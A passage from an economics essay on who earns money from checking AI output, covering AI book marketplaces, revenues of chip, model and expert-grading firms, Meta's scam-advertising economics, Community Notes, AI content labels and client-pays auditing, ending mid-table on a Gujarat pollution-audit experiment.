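Suppose a site takes 30% of each sale, so it earns $3 when it sells a bad $10 book. Suppose also that if the site removed the book, half the buyers would buy another $10 book and half would buy nothing. Removing it would then cost the site an average of $1.50 for each copy it would have sold. If a regular customer spends $100 a year, the site earns $30 of that in commission. Over a year, removing the book pays only if the book would otherwise drive away more than one buyer in 20.

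Filtering out bad products is most profitable when buyers notice the faults and can easily shop elsewhere. It is least profitable for credence goods, whose faults buyers don't notice, and on a site as dominant as Amazon. The profit also depends on what buyers would have bought instead. If everyone who bought a bad book would otherwise have bought another on the site at the same price, the site could remove the bad one without losing revenue.

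A subscription changes the sum. Deezer earns nothing extra when a subscriber plays one more song, so it can delete an unplayed AI track without losing revenue, and it saves the storage. Volume still helps a subscription service if variety attracts new subscribers, as it may on the stock-image site, but 90,000 more tracks a day that people don't play will hardly do that. (Platforms that live on advertising have different incentives again.)

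### Ranking instead of certificates

The book and image studies both suggest that buyers can gain from a flood of AI-made goods even if no outside body certifies them. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) calls the extra choice "a modest social gain" if people can easily ignore the bad books. Ranking makes this easy because the first few readers' purchases and ratings move a new book up or down the list that later readers see.

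It is hard to sell an expert's certificate for a novel when a popularity list already provides most of the benefit, and the marketplace doesn't pay the readers whose choices created the list. Suppose readers enjoy 90% of the $5 novels near the top of the list, and 95% of those that a paid expert has also approved. If a novel is worth $8 to a reader who enjoys it and nothing to one who doesn't, the expert's approval is worth 40 cents a copy.

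Those first readers are limited in number, however. If readers together tried 600,000 unranked books a month, 100,000 new releases would get an average of six trial readers each, and 300,000 would get two. A good book by an unknown author is then more likely to go unnoticed, much as Kuhle's readers ignore the careful newcomer. Established authors, whose fans will try anything they write, don't have this problem.

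Popularity also measures only what readers can judge. They know whether a thriller bored them, but someone who feels better after a month of following a diet book can't tell whether its advice was sound. Among Reimers and Waldfogel's 30 categories, general fiction grew by only about 30% between its busiest months of 2022 and 2025, while self-help grew more than fivefold and travel ninefold. AI shares are also high in health, fitness and dieting. Much of the influx has been advice books, for which a good rating is the weakest evidence of accuracy.

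## Who has earned the money so far

If income is moving to the people who check AI output, some of it should already show up in company accounts and wages. Three kinds of firm sell something close to checking. Expert-data firms hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write training material for AI models and grade the models' answers. Compliance automation firms sell software that gathers the evidence a company needs for a security certificate. AI assurance providers test and audit AI systems for the companies that build or use them.

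The table compares their sales with those of chip and model companies. Some of the figures are annualised, which means they state a 12-month sales pace, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) explains. A firm usually calculates this by multiplying its latest month's sales by 12, so one that sold $10 million of services in June can report $120 million even if it sold nothing in May.

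| | What the figure covers | Pace per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips: NVIDIA's data centre business | $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | $430 billion | company statement |
| AI models: Anthropic | $17 billion in July to September 2026 | $68 billion | stock-market filing |
| AI models: OpenAI | annualised, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | press report |
| Expert data: Mercor | annualised, June 2026 | over $2 billion | chief executive's statement |
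| Expert data: Mercor | annualised, end of October 2026 | $3 billion | investor-research estimate |
| Compliance: Vanta | recurring revenue, April 2026 | $0.3 billion | investor-research estimate |
| Compliance: Drata | recurring revenue, January 2025 | $0.1 billion | investor-research estimate |
| AI assurance: 524 British firms | value added, 2024 | $1.3 billion | government estimate |

The October figure for Mercor comes from Sacra, a research firm that serves investors. The two compliance figures come from *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* (Asplund, 2026), also written for Sacra. Vanta and Drata mostly sell ordinary security compliance, so only part of their revenue relates to AI. The last row is the weakest. It comes from a British government report, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), and measures value added, which is sales minus the cost of goods and services bought in. Only 84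 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance.

The companies in the table that sell checking take in less than $5 billion a year, even with Mercor at $3 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion. The table leaves out several of Mercor's competitors, including Scale AI and Surge AI. If those competitors together earned five times as much as Mercor, OpenAI and Anthropic would still take in about six times as much as all the companies that sell checking.

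Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, and it has grown since. But Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI could report $80, so part of Anthropic's lead may come from this difference in accounting.

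### Most of the profit is in chips

Revenue is a poor measure of rent because a firm can sell a lot and keep very little. NVIDIA's operating profit for the quarter was $77.5 billion, or 67 cents of every dollar of sales. That is nearly three times the $27 billion of combined revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had in their latest reported quarter. OpenAI had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, but made a 15% profit excluding stock-based pay and some large charitable charges.

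The rows of the table can't be added together, because they count some of the same money more than once. More than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of 2026 went on computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Revenue was $33.2 billion, so this spending equalled at least 52 cents of each dollar that customers paid. Some of that money ends up with NVIDIA, directly or through the companies that run data centres.

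Catalini and colleagues predicted that the price of measurable work would fall toward the cost of computing power, and the model companies' accounts somewhat fit that prediction. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recent growth. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Its total revenue still rose by over $5 billion because customers used its models so much more.

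Their other prediction, that rents go to whatever stays scarce, also fits, except that the scarce thing so far is computing power. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing deals, which, according to its filing, cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. NVIDIA doubled its revenue in a year, and its gross margin (the share of sales left after the direct cost of the goods) rose slightly from 73.4% to 74.8%. This is like the hotel in the earlier example doubling its rooms without having to cut its price.

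Chip makers' income depends partly on the model companies increasing their sales. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $69.8 billion by the end of next September. That $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between September and November, and its latest quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections.

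These numbers also include some payment for checking. When a developer has one AI agent write a program and another review it, the model company bills for both and doesn't separate them in its accounts.

### Paying experts to grade the machine

Mercor is the clearest case of a firm that makes money from human judgments about AI output. Its contractors, who include doctors, lawyers and researchers with doctorates, assess answers from AI models. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. This is consistent with an annualised $2 billion in June, because monthly revenue rose sharply between January and June.

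About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build AI models. They buy expert grades mainly to improve their models, so this revenue is stronger evidence of demand for training than for assurance. The experts are paid by the hour to train their replacements, an example of the codifier's curse.

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's article. Its gross margin was about 27% last year and 33% in the second quarter, less than half of NVIDIA's. The company expects 46% next year and 56% by 2030. If it reaches 56%, at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue will be left for the contractors who do the checking and all other direct costs, down from about 67 cents for the contractors alone.

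Mercor is now trying to sell evaluation to ordinary companies, which is a much better test of the first claim. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that models lack information about how a particular firm does a job, including its systems, policies and standards. Mercor therefore builds each customer a benchmark, a set of test tasks based on the customer's real work. It expects AI start-ups and large companies to bring in more revenue than the model builders by 2028. The forecast comes from a company that is raising money, but it is specific enough to check.

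Investors seem to believe some of it. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that the company's valuation has doubled since October 2025. Even if the plan works, it may not create steady work for experts. Once they have written a benchmark, a company can run every new model through it, and if software can mark the answers, the experts needn't come back until the job changes. Some researchers also expect part of the human feedback to be replaced by simulated software environments, where a model can practise tasks and be scored on whether it succeeded. In July, Mercor bought a start-up that builds such environments.

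Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, which presumably exclude contractors' pay. So some of the money for checking also goes to computing power.

### Why a small market could hide a lot of checking

Most checking never appears as a sale. Suppose an engineer costs a company $200,000 a year and spends a fifth of the time reviewing other people's code. That is $40,000 of checking, which the company records as salary. At that rate, 75,000 engineers would do $3 billion of checking a year, as much as Mercor's annualised revenue in October, and the United States has well over a million software developers. If AI doubled the time those 75,000 engineers spend on reviews, they would do another $3 billion of checking, but no firm in the table would earn more.

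A valuable check can also be cheap. In the ten-report example, a perfect check on a $1,000 report was worth $100 to the client. If many people can do the check and it takes $5 of their time, competition will push its price toward $5. The client keeps the other $95, but only the $5 appears in a revenue table. Lean is an extreme case, because it is the most reliable check mathematicians have ever had and anyone can download it for free.

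The low revenue of the checking firms is therefore weak evidence of how much checking is worth, but better evidence of who gets paid for it. If outside checkers were already collecting large rents, the payments would be hard to keep out of the accounts. Rents for checkers inside firms would have to show up in their pay.

### What checkers earn

Mercor said in October 2025 that its experts earned over $85 an hour on average. This is a good wage, but there may not be much work. Two thirds of its revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $409 million, which would pay for 4.8 million hours at $85 an hour, or fewer than 5,000 full-time jobs. Foody writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid". Split equally among them, that money would come to about $82 each for the six months, so most must have done little or no paid work.

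An hourly rate alone doesn't show whether checking earns a premium. A lawyer who gets $120 an hour for grading contracts, and could get $120 for drafting them, earns nothing extra by checking. If drafting paid only $100, the other $20 would be a premium. To measure that premium, researchers would need to compare what similar people earn for the two kinds of work and follow the gap over time.

Payroll data don't separate pay for producing from pay for checking, because a senior programmer writes code, reviews code and sits in meetings for a single salary. But they do show how employment has changed at different career stages. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In the first version, from August 2025, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022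 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

This pattern is what one would expect if firms were giving the drafting to AI and keeping experienced people to check it. It could also appear if AI could replace a new graduate's knowledge but not a veteran's, whether or not the veteran checks anything. Critics add that technology firms overhired during the pandemic and that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and companies short of money often stop hiring juniors first. In the paper, the pattern holds when technology firms are excluded and when workers are compared within the same firm. These checks answer much of the objection, but they can't rule out every other change that affected young programmers and call-centre workers after 2022.

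The result on pay fits the first claim less well. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that employment adjusted much more than wages did. If experienced checkers had become scarce, firms should have bid up their pay, and there was little sign of that. But the data end in 2025, and salaries usually change slowly. The shortage that Catalini and colleagues expect from the missing junior loop would also take years to develop.

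*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours by 2024. Todd wrote in October 2026 that there had still been no large effects on employment or GDP across the economy. These findings don't contradict the American result, because workers aged 22 to 25 in a few occupations are a small part of the labour force. But they make it hard to believe that checkers in general have had a big pay rise.

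### Other places the money could go

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb proposed a different complement to cheap AI in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They describe AI as a tool for prediction and argue that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable. By judgment they mean deciding how much each possible outcome matters. For example, if carrying an umbrella is a $2 nuisance and getting wet is a $10 one, a person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. For someone who sees getting wet as only a $5 nuisance, the threshold is 40%. A forecast can't determine how much someone minds getting wet. Checking the forecast's accuracy is a separate job, which a machine might do. This account would gain support if the people who decide what to build or prove earned more in fields where machines do nearly all the checking, such as formally verified software.

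Gans and Goldfarb (2026) make a more general argument in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a product's quality is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one bad task can ruin the whole product, just as the failure of a rubber O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product worth $1,000 at perfect quality requires five tasks, and the first four have a quality of 0.9 each, raising the last from 0.8 to 0.9 adds $66. If machines do the first four at 0.99, the same improvement adds $96. Workers can also put all their time into the tasks that machines don't do.

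The task left for people might be checking, but it could just as well be lifting a patient or calming an angry client. The claim that value moves to checking would then be true only where checking is the task machines can't do. Evidence for the broader account would be pay that rises in jobs where the remaining task doesn't involve checking, then falls once a machine learns that task. The broader account seems more plausible than a premium for checking everywhere, given how quickly machines have taken over the checking of proofs.

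Some money goes to whoever controls access to customers. The stock-image site keeps most of each sale, and cloud companies take a share of some AI sales because their customers already buy from them. The site also checks images, so its share might partly be payment for checking. A marketplace that checks very little but still maintains or raises its commission as the number of sellers grows would be clearer evidence that access itself earns money. Sellers there would also spend more on advertising, because buyers' attention would be scarce.

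Sellers of computing power have earned by far the most money to date. If NVIDIA still keeps two thirds of its sales as operating profit once supply catches up with demand and Anthropic no longer has to pay extra for short-term capacity, those profits come from something more durable than a shortage, such as the difficulty of designing a rival chip.

People may also spend what they save on things they value because a person provides them, such as a concert, a haircut or an hour with a therapist. These services don't get cheaper when text and images do, so they could take a growing share of spending. A lasting price premium for human work over equally good AI work would suggest this is happening. Cultural goods haven't shown much of one yet. Human-made images lost sales on the stock-image site even though the AI images were labeled. But people are unlikely to buy stock photos for human contact,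 so live performance or personal care would be a fairer test.

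## What advertising-funded platforms spend on checking

Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X are free for most users and earn most of their money from advertisers. A user who falls for a fake investment offer there hasn't bought anything from the platform, so the platform has nothing to refund.

Suppose a group of dubious advertisers pays a platform $10 million a year. Reviewing them all would cost $1 million, and banning the fraudsters among them would lose the platform $6 million in advertising revenue. If the platform leaves them alone, it expects to lose $2 million because users leave, $1 million because honest advertisers don't want to appear beside scams, and $1 million in fines. Checking would cost $7 million and save $4 million, so the platform doesn't check. Expected fines would have to rise above $4 million before checking saved more than it cost.

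The users might be losing $50 million to the fraudsters, but that affects the platform's calculation only through the fines and the departures. This is the under-checking that Catalini and colleagues described, except that their firm skipped checks to save on checking, whereas most of this platform's cost is the revenue it would lose by acting on the results.

### Advertising compared with subscription

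*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models how a platform's source of income affects what it removes. People's positions are spread evenly from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme), and each person posts material that matches their position. Reading the site is worth *v* to each person, minus an amount for every post more extreme than their own. Posting is worth α times the person's position, so extreme people enjoy it most. The platform removes everything above a cutoff *y*, and the people who posted it leave.

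With a cutoff of *y*, the site is worth *v* − *y*²/2 to the mildest person, who stays only if *y* is at most √(2*v*). A site funded by advertising tries to maximize its audience. If it moderates at all, it sets the cutoff at √(2*v*), because a lower one would drive out extreme people without attracting anyone new. A subscription site must also leave the mildest person enough enjoyment to cover the fee. Its best fee is 2*v*/3, which lowers the cutoff to √(2*v*/3).

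With *v* at 0.24, the model gives these results:

| | Posting matters little (α = 0.2) | Posting matters more (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising site removes | the most extreme 31% | the most extreme 31% |
| Subscription site removes | the most extreme 60% | nothing |

Advertising therefore leads to less removal than fees do in the first column and more in the second. In the second, a platform that charges a fee has less reason to remove posts, because extreme people will pay well to post and the fee has already put off the mild people who would have objected.

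In the first column, the cutoff that gives users the most total enjoyment would remove 40%. The advertising site removes less than that because it earns as much from someone who barely tolerates the site as from someone who loves it.

An advertising-funded site may turn down a perfect filter even if it costs nothing. With an imperfect filter, some people who post extreme content stay on the site because enough of their posts survive, and advertisers pay to reach them too. This happens only if people don't mind much when the site deletes their posts. A subscription site always prefers the better filter, because it can charge for the improvement.

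Liu and colleagues also had people grade the written policies of 103 social media platforms. Only two platforms didn't moderate, and both were funded by subscription. Those funded by advertising tended to have looser rules. Both findings fit the model, but a written policy is weak evidence of what a platform removes.

### When advertisers want a cleaner site

Advertisers can push a platform the other way. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the media buyer GroupM classed it as "high-risk" for brands, and some luxury brands stopped advertising there. Madio and Quinn, in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, build a model around this concern. The platform's profit is

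*a* × *p* − *C*(*m*)

where *a* is the number of advertisers, *p* is the price each one pays, and *C*(*m*) is the cost of moderating with intensity *m*. That cost climbs faster as the platform moves on to harder cases.

Stricter moderation protects advertisers' reputations, but it may change the size of the audience. Suppose a site has a million users, each worth 10 cents to an advertiser, and its nastier content does $20,000 of damage to the advertiser's brand. Ad space on the site is worth $80,000. If the platform removes the content and 10% of users leave because they liked it, the space is worth $90,000. If 30% leave, it is worth only $70,000, and the platform would do better to leave the content up even if moderation were free.

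In Madio and Quinn's model, a platform can moderate too much or too little. It moderates too much when advertisers have a lot to lose and users don't much care. It can moderate too little even when users and advertisers both dislike the content, because a cleaner site attracts more advertising, which users also dislike. Madio and Quinn find that a tax on advertising revenue makes the platform moderate less, since each advertiser it attracts by moderating is then worth less to it. Stronger competition for users also tends to reduce moderation. A legal minimum level of moderation raises the price of advertising but still leaves advertisers better off, while users may be worse off if more advertising follows.

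In both models, people post bad material on advertising-funded sites for free. But a fraudulent advertiser pays the platform, which gives the platform a more direct reason to keep the material up.

### Scam advertising at Meta

In November and December 2025, Reuters published details from internal documents of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles, which include Meta's replies.

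| What Meta's staff wrote | What Meta's spokesman replied |
|---|---|
| Scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of revenue in 2024, or about $16 billion | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and the true share was lower, but he gave no new figure |
| In the first half of 2025, the team vetting dubious advertisers couldn't take actions costing over 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit |
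| Leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation | That isn't company policy |

The $16 billion covers illegal gambling and banned medical products as well as scams. A narrower estimate put revenue from "higher risk" scam advertisements, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion a year. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of these advertisements a day.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Some threshold is reasonable, because a wrongful ban can ruin an honest small business. But 95% is the right threshold only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. If the software's estimates are accurate, a hundred advertisers with a 90% chance of being fraudsters include about 90 fraudsters, and none of them would be banned under this rule.

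Meta sells advertising by auction, and it charged suspected advertisers who fell short of that threshold a penalty on top of the price. The spokesman said that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly, so the penalty seems to have deterred some fraud. Meta also earned more from each suspect who still won an auction, which offset some of the lost revenue.

The 0.15% limit came to about $135 million for the half-year, and revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers counted towards it. In a November 2024 document, Meta's staff put six months' revenue from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion. If that revenue continued at the same rate, the team could have blocked less than 4% of it before reaching the limit.

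Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to the same November document, the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam advertising. With these figures in the calculation from the start of this section, the fine is too small to change the answer.

Concern about losing advertisers did have some effect on what Meta checked. In 2022, it told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because those scams could upset advertisers and public figures. This is close to what Madio and Quinn's model would predict. A scam that uses an invented investment fund carries less of that risk because there is no brand owner to complain.

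Meta aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. Its spokesman said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% in 18 months. This is encouraging, but reports are an imperfect measure because people who get no response may stop reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

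Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that technology wasn't the main obstacle to reducing banned advertising. In 2024, about 19% of Meta's $18 billion in revenue from China came from scams and other banned ads. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. Meta says the team was always meant to be temporary and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

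Generative AI makes fraudulent advertisements cheaper to produce, and Meta supplies some of that AI. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought test advertisements promising returns of 10% a week, which reached more than 20,000 users. Meta's AI tool generated ten alternative versions, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

### Checking who the advertisers are

A platform doesn't have to judge every advertisement if it can find out who is paying for it. A banned fraudster who must prove their identity can't simply open another account. Identity checks are imperfect, since consultants hired by Meta found that fraudsters in China used AI to forge identity papers. Meta's staff still thought the checks would reduce scams and that they could introduce them in any country within six weeks.

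Verifying every advertiser would cost Meta an estimated $2 billion or so. Blocking some of those advertisers could also cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

In 2024 Taiwan's government told Meta it would fine the company $180,000 for each scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. About $342 million of Meta's annual advertising there broke its rules, and 1,900 fines would have equalled that sum. Meta's staff calculated that leaving Taiwan would cost less than disobeying, and the company complied by verifying advertisers.

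Taiwan's government reports that investment scam advertisements fell by 96%, though it took other measures alongside compulsory verification, including its own AI scanner. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and other places with compulsory verification, scam advertisements immediately fell by up to 29%. Meta's software then showed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries, which recovered much of the revenue but moved the harm to those users. A country that acts alone in requiring verification can therefore make other countries worse off.

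In Japan, Meta found a cheaper way to satisfy the government than verifying advertisers. Officials judged its progress against scams by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms. Meta's staff worked out which search terms the officials were likely to use, ran those searches and deleted the scams they found. After a few months they could go days without finding any, and Japan didn't make verification compulsory.

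Meta's spokesman points out that this removed the advertisements from the platforms as well as the library, so some users were better off. But it cleaned up the part that officials inspected, and staff described the aim as making scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Officials could no longer learn much from the search results about what ordinary users saw, so the inspection gave only superficial assurance. Meta later used the method in other countries.

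### Bigger fines, and lawsuits that fail

In March, Meta (2026) announced a target of getting 90% of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year, up from 70%. It says the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. When The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported the target, Meta said verification works best as one layer among several. But the target is a share of revenue, and small advertisers can do a lot of harm within the remaining 10%.

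Two dismissals in American courts have reduced Meta's legal risk from scams. In June, a federal judge dismissed a case about fraudulent property advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). In the other case, the judge found that federal securities law barred investors' state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. Meta has also claimed immunity under Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation of America disputes this in a case covered by MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

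State governments may be harder to defeat. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that on 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertising. The state wants penalties for each violation and the return of the profits. Meta calls the suit "unfounded" and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year. A day before the suit, a judge had ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for misleading consumers about privacy. That case wasn't about scams, but an expected fine of $1 billion looks rather low in comparison.

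On 3 December, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta hadn't properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements, including those with AI-generated public figures, or done enough to detect the fake accounts behind them. The Commission suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejects the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which relays Associated Press reporting.

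If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Based on 2024 revenue, that would be about $9.9 billion, more than Meta's annual income from high-risk scam advertisements worldwide. Meta's staff expected $1 billion in fines when this ceiling already existed, so they probably thought a fine near the maximum was unlikely. They were more worried about having to repay victims. One internal analysis estimated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost up to $9.3 billion, close to the highest estimate of the first-year cost of verifying every advertiser worldwide.

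### From paid fact-checkers to volunteers

Platforms don't charge people to write ordinary posts, but they still have to decide whether to pay someone to check them. From 2016, Meta paid independent fact-checking organisations to review posts. When they rated a post false, Meta attached a warning and showed it to fewer people. In January 2025, Meta announced it would end the programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users, as X already did with Community Notes.

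Volunteers write and rate these notes. A note appears only if enough raters find it helpful, including raters who have usually disagreed in the past. This makes it hard for one political camp to push notes through, but a correct note on a divisive subject may never appear because one side won't rate it helpful. On Meta's platforms, a note doesn't reduce the reach of the post it corrects.

The notes that do appear can be very good. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues examined 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines on X and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. Volunteers can also cover subjects that a small professional team would never reach. Readers who distrust fact-checkers may accept a correction that people from both sides have approved.

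Community Notes on X are weak on coverage and speed. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, looked at 1.76 million notes written between 2021 and early 2025 and found that over 90% had never been published. Those published in 2025 took 14 days on average, down from more than 100 in 2022, but after 14 days most people who were going to see a post had already seen it. Notes also often link to professional fact-checks, so a platform that stops paying for fact-checks may weaken its notes too.

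X began letting AI programs write notes in July 2025, with people still rating them. The programs can draft a note within minutes and could cover posts that no volunteer gets round to. But a shortage of drafts wasn't the main problem if nine in ten were already going unpublished. Like the team in the ten-report example, X has made drafting easier while the raters' time is still limited.

### Labels for AI-made pictures and video

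A platform could also tell users which pictures and videos came from an AI. Content Credentials, an industry standard, are meant to make this easy. When a camera or an AI tool creates a file, it attaches a record of how the file was made, a digital signature, and a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If someone later alters the picture or the record, the two no longer match, and software can report the mismatch.

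The record is much easier to lose than to forge. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many platforms discard it when they compress an upload. A missing record doesn't show whether a picture is genuine, since most genuine photographs never had one. Some AI tools also hide a watermark in the picture, which is more likely to survive compression, but the platform needs the right detector to read it.

Even if the record arrives intact, it only informs users if the platform shows it to them. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded one AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test that year with 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on several major platforms. The platforms correctly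 labelled only about 30% of the posts.

Reading an attached record costs a platform almost nothing, so cost can't explain these results. But a label might make people less interested in a video, and no advertiser pays extra for the label. Deezer, which depends heavily on subscribers, is building a filter for AI music, as one might expect from Liu and colleagues' model. But Deezer is only one company, and it also sells its detector.

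EU law divides the work of labelling AI content among AI companies, the people who use their tools, and platforms. Under the AI Act's transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can detect. Those who use AI to make a deepfake, a realistic imitation of a real person, place or event, must disclose it, with lighter rules for art and satire. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures a very large platform may have to take to reduce its risks, though the AI Act doesn't itself require platforms to show the mark to their users.

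## What happens when the audited party pays the auditor

Japanese officials ran their own searches of Meta's advertisements, but in most outside checks the organisation under inspection hires the inspector. A company pays the accountants who audit its books, a borrower pays for its own credit rating, and a software firm buys a security report to show customers. In this client-pays model, the checker's income comes from the party that wants to pass. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked any other way.

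An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it and perhaps lose the client, or hide it and perhaps get caught. Let *q* be the chance that the client leaves after a bad report, and *R* the future income from that client. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects a false report, and *L* the penalty, including lost business. In purely financial terms, honesty pays if

*q* × *R* < *p* × *L*

Suppose a client is worth $100,000 in future income to its auditor and has a 50% chance of leaving if the report is honest. An honest report then costs the auditor $50,000 on average. If a dishonest report has a 2% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $2.5 million to outweigh that loss. An auditing firm worth $1 million can't pay that much, so no fine would be large enough to deter it.

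Raising the chance of detection to 20% would lower the necessary penalty to $250,000. If the client couldn't dismiss the auditor, *q* would be zero and even a small penalty might be enough.

Many auditors would refuse to lie even if lying earned them more. But a client who wants a lenient auditor only has to find one, and the auditors who refuse lose that client's business.

### Why a large auditor might be more honest

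DeAngelo (1981) argued in *Auditor size and audit quality* that large audit firms have more to lose from being caught lying. Suppose one firm has 101 clients and another has 11, each worth $100,000 in future income. If being caught lying for one client would drive away half of the others, it would cost the large firm $5 million and the small one $500,000. If both firms have a 2% chance of being caught, only the large one has a financial reason to be honest.

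Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, fits this argument poorly. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000 and had worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year. Even with a 2% chance of detection, Andersen was risking far more than it stood to gain, and the scandal destroyed the firm.

One explanation is that the partners who run an audit decide what goes in the report, and a single client can make up much of their work. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), published a year before Enron collapsed, looked for this problem in the decisions of individual offices and found the reverse. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to get a warning that they might not survive. Larger clients also had less room to adjust their reported earnings. The paper attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations, which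 a big client's failure can damage badly. DeAngelo's argument may therefore be right on average but still fail in the cases that matter most.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on the client-pays model comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. The auditor visits three times a year to measure the plant's air and water pollution.

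The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and an auditor couldn't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system among 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to it for two years, starting in 2009.

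| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | the plant | the researchers, at random |
| Who pays | the plant, about 24,000 rupees | a central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Who re-checks the auditor | almost nobody | independent engineers, who repeat 20% of the readings |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | no | in the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half |

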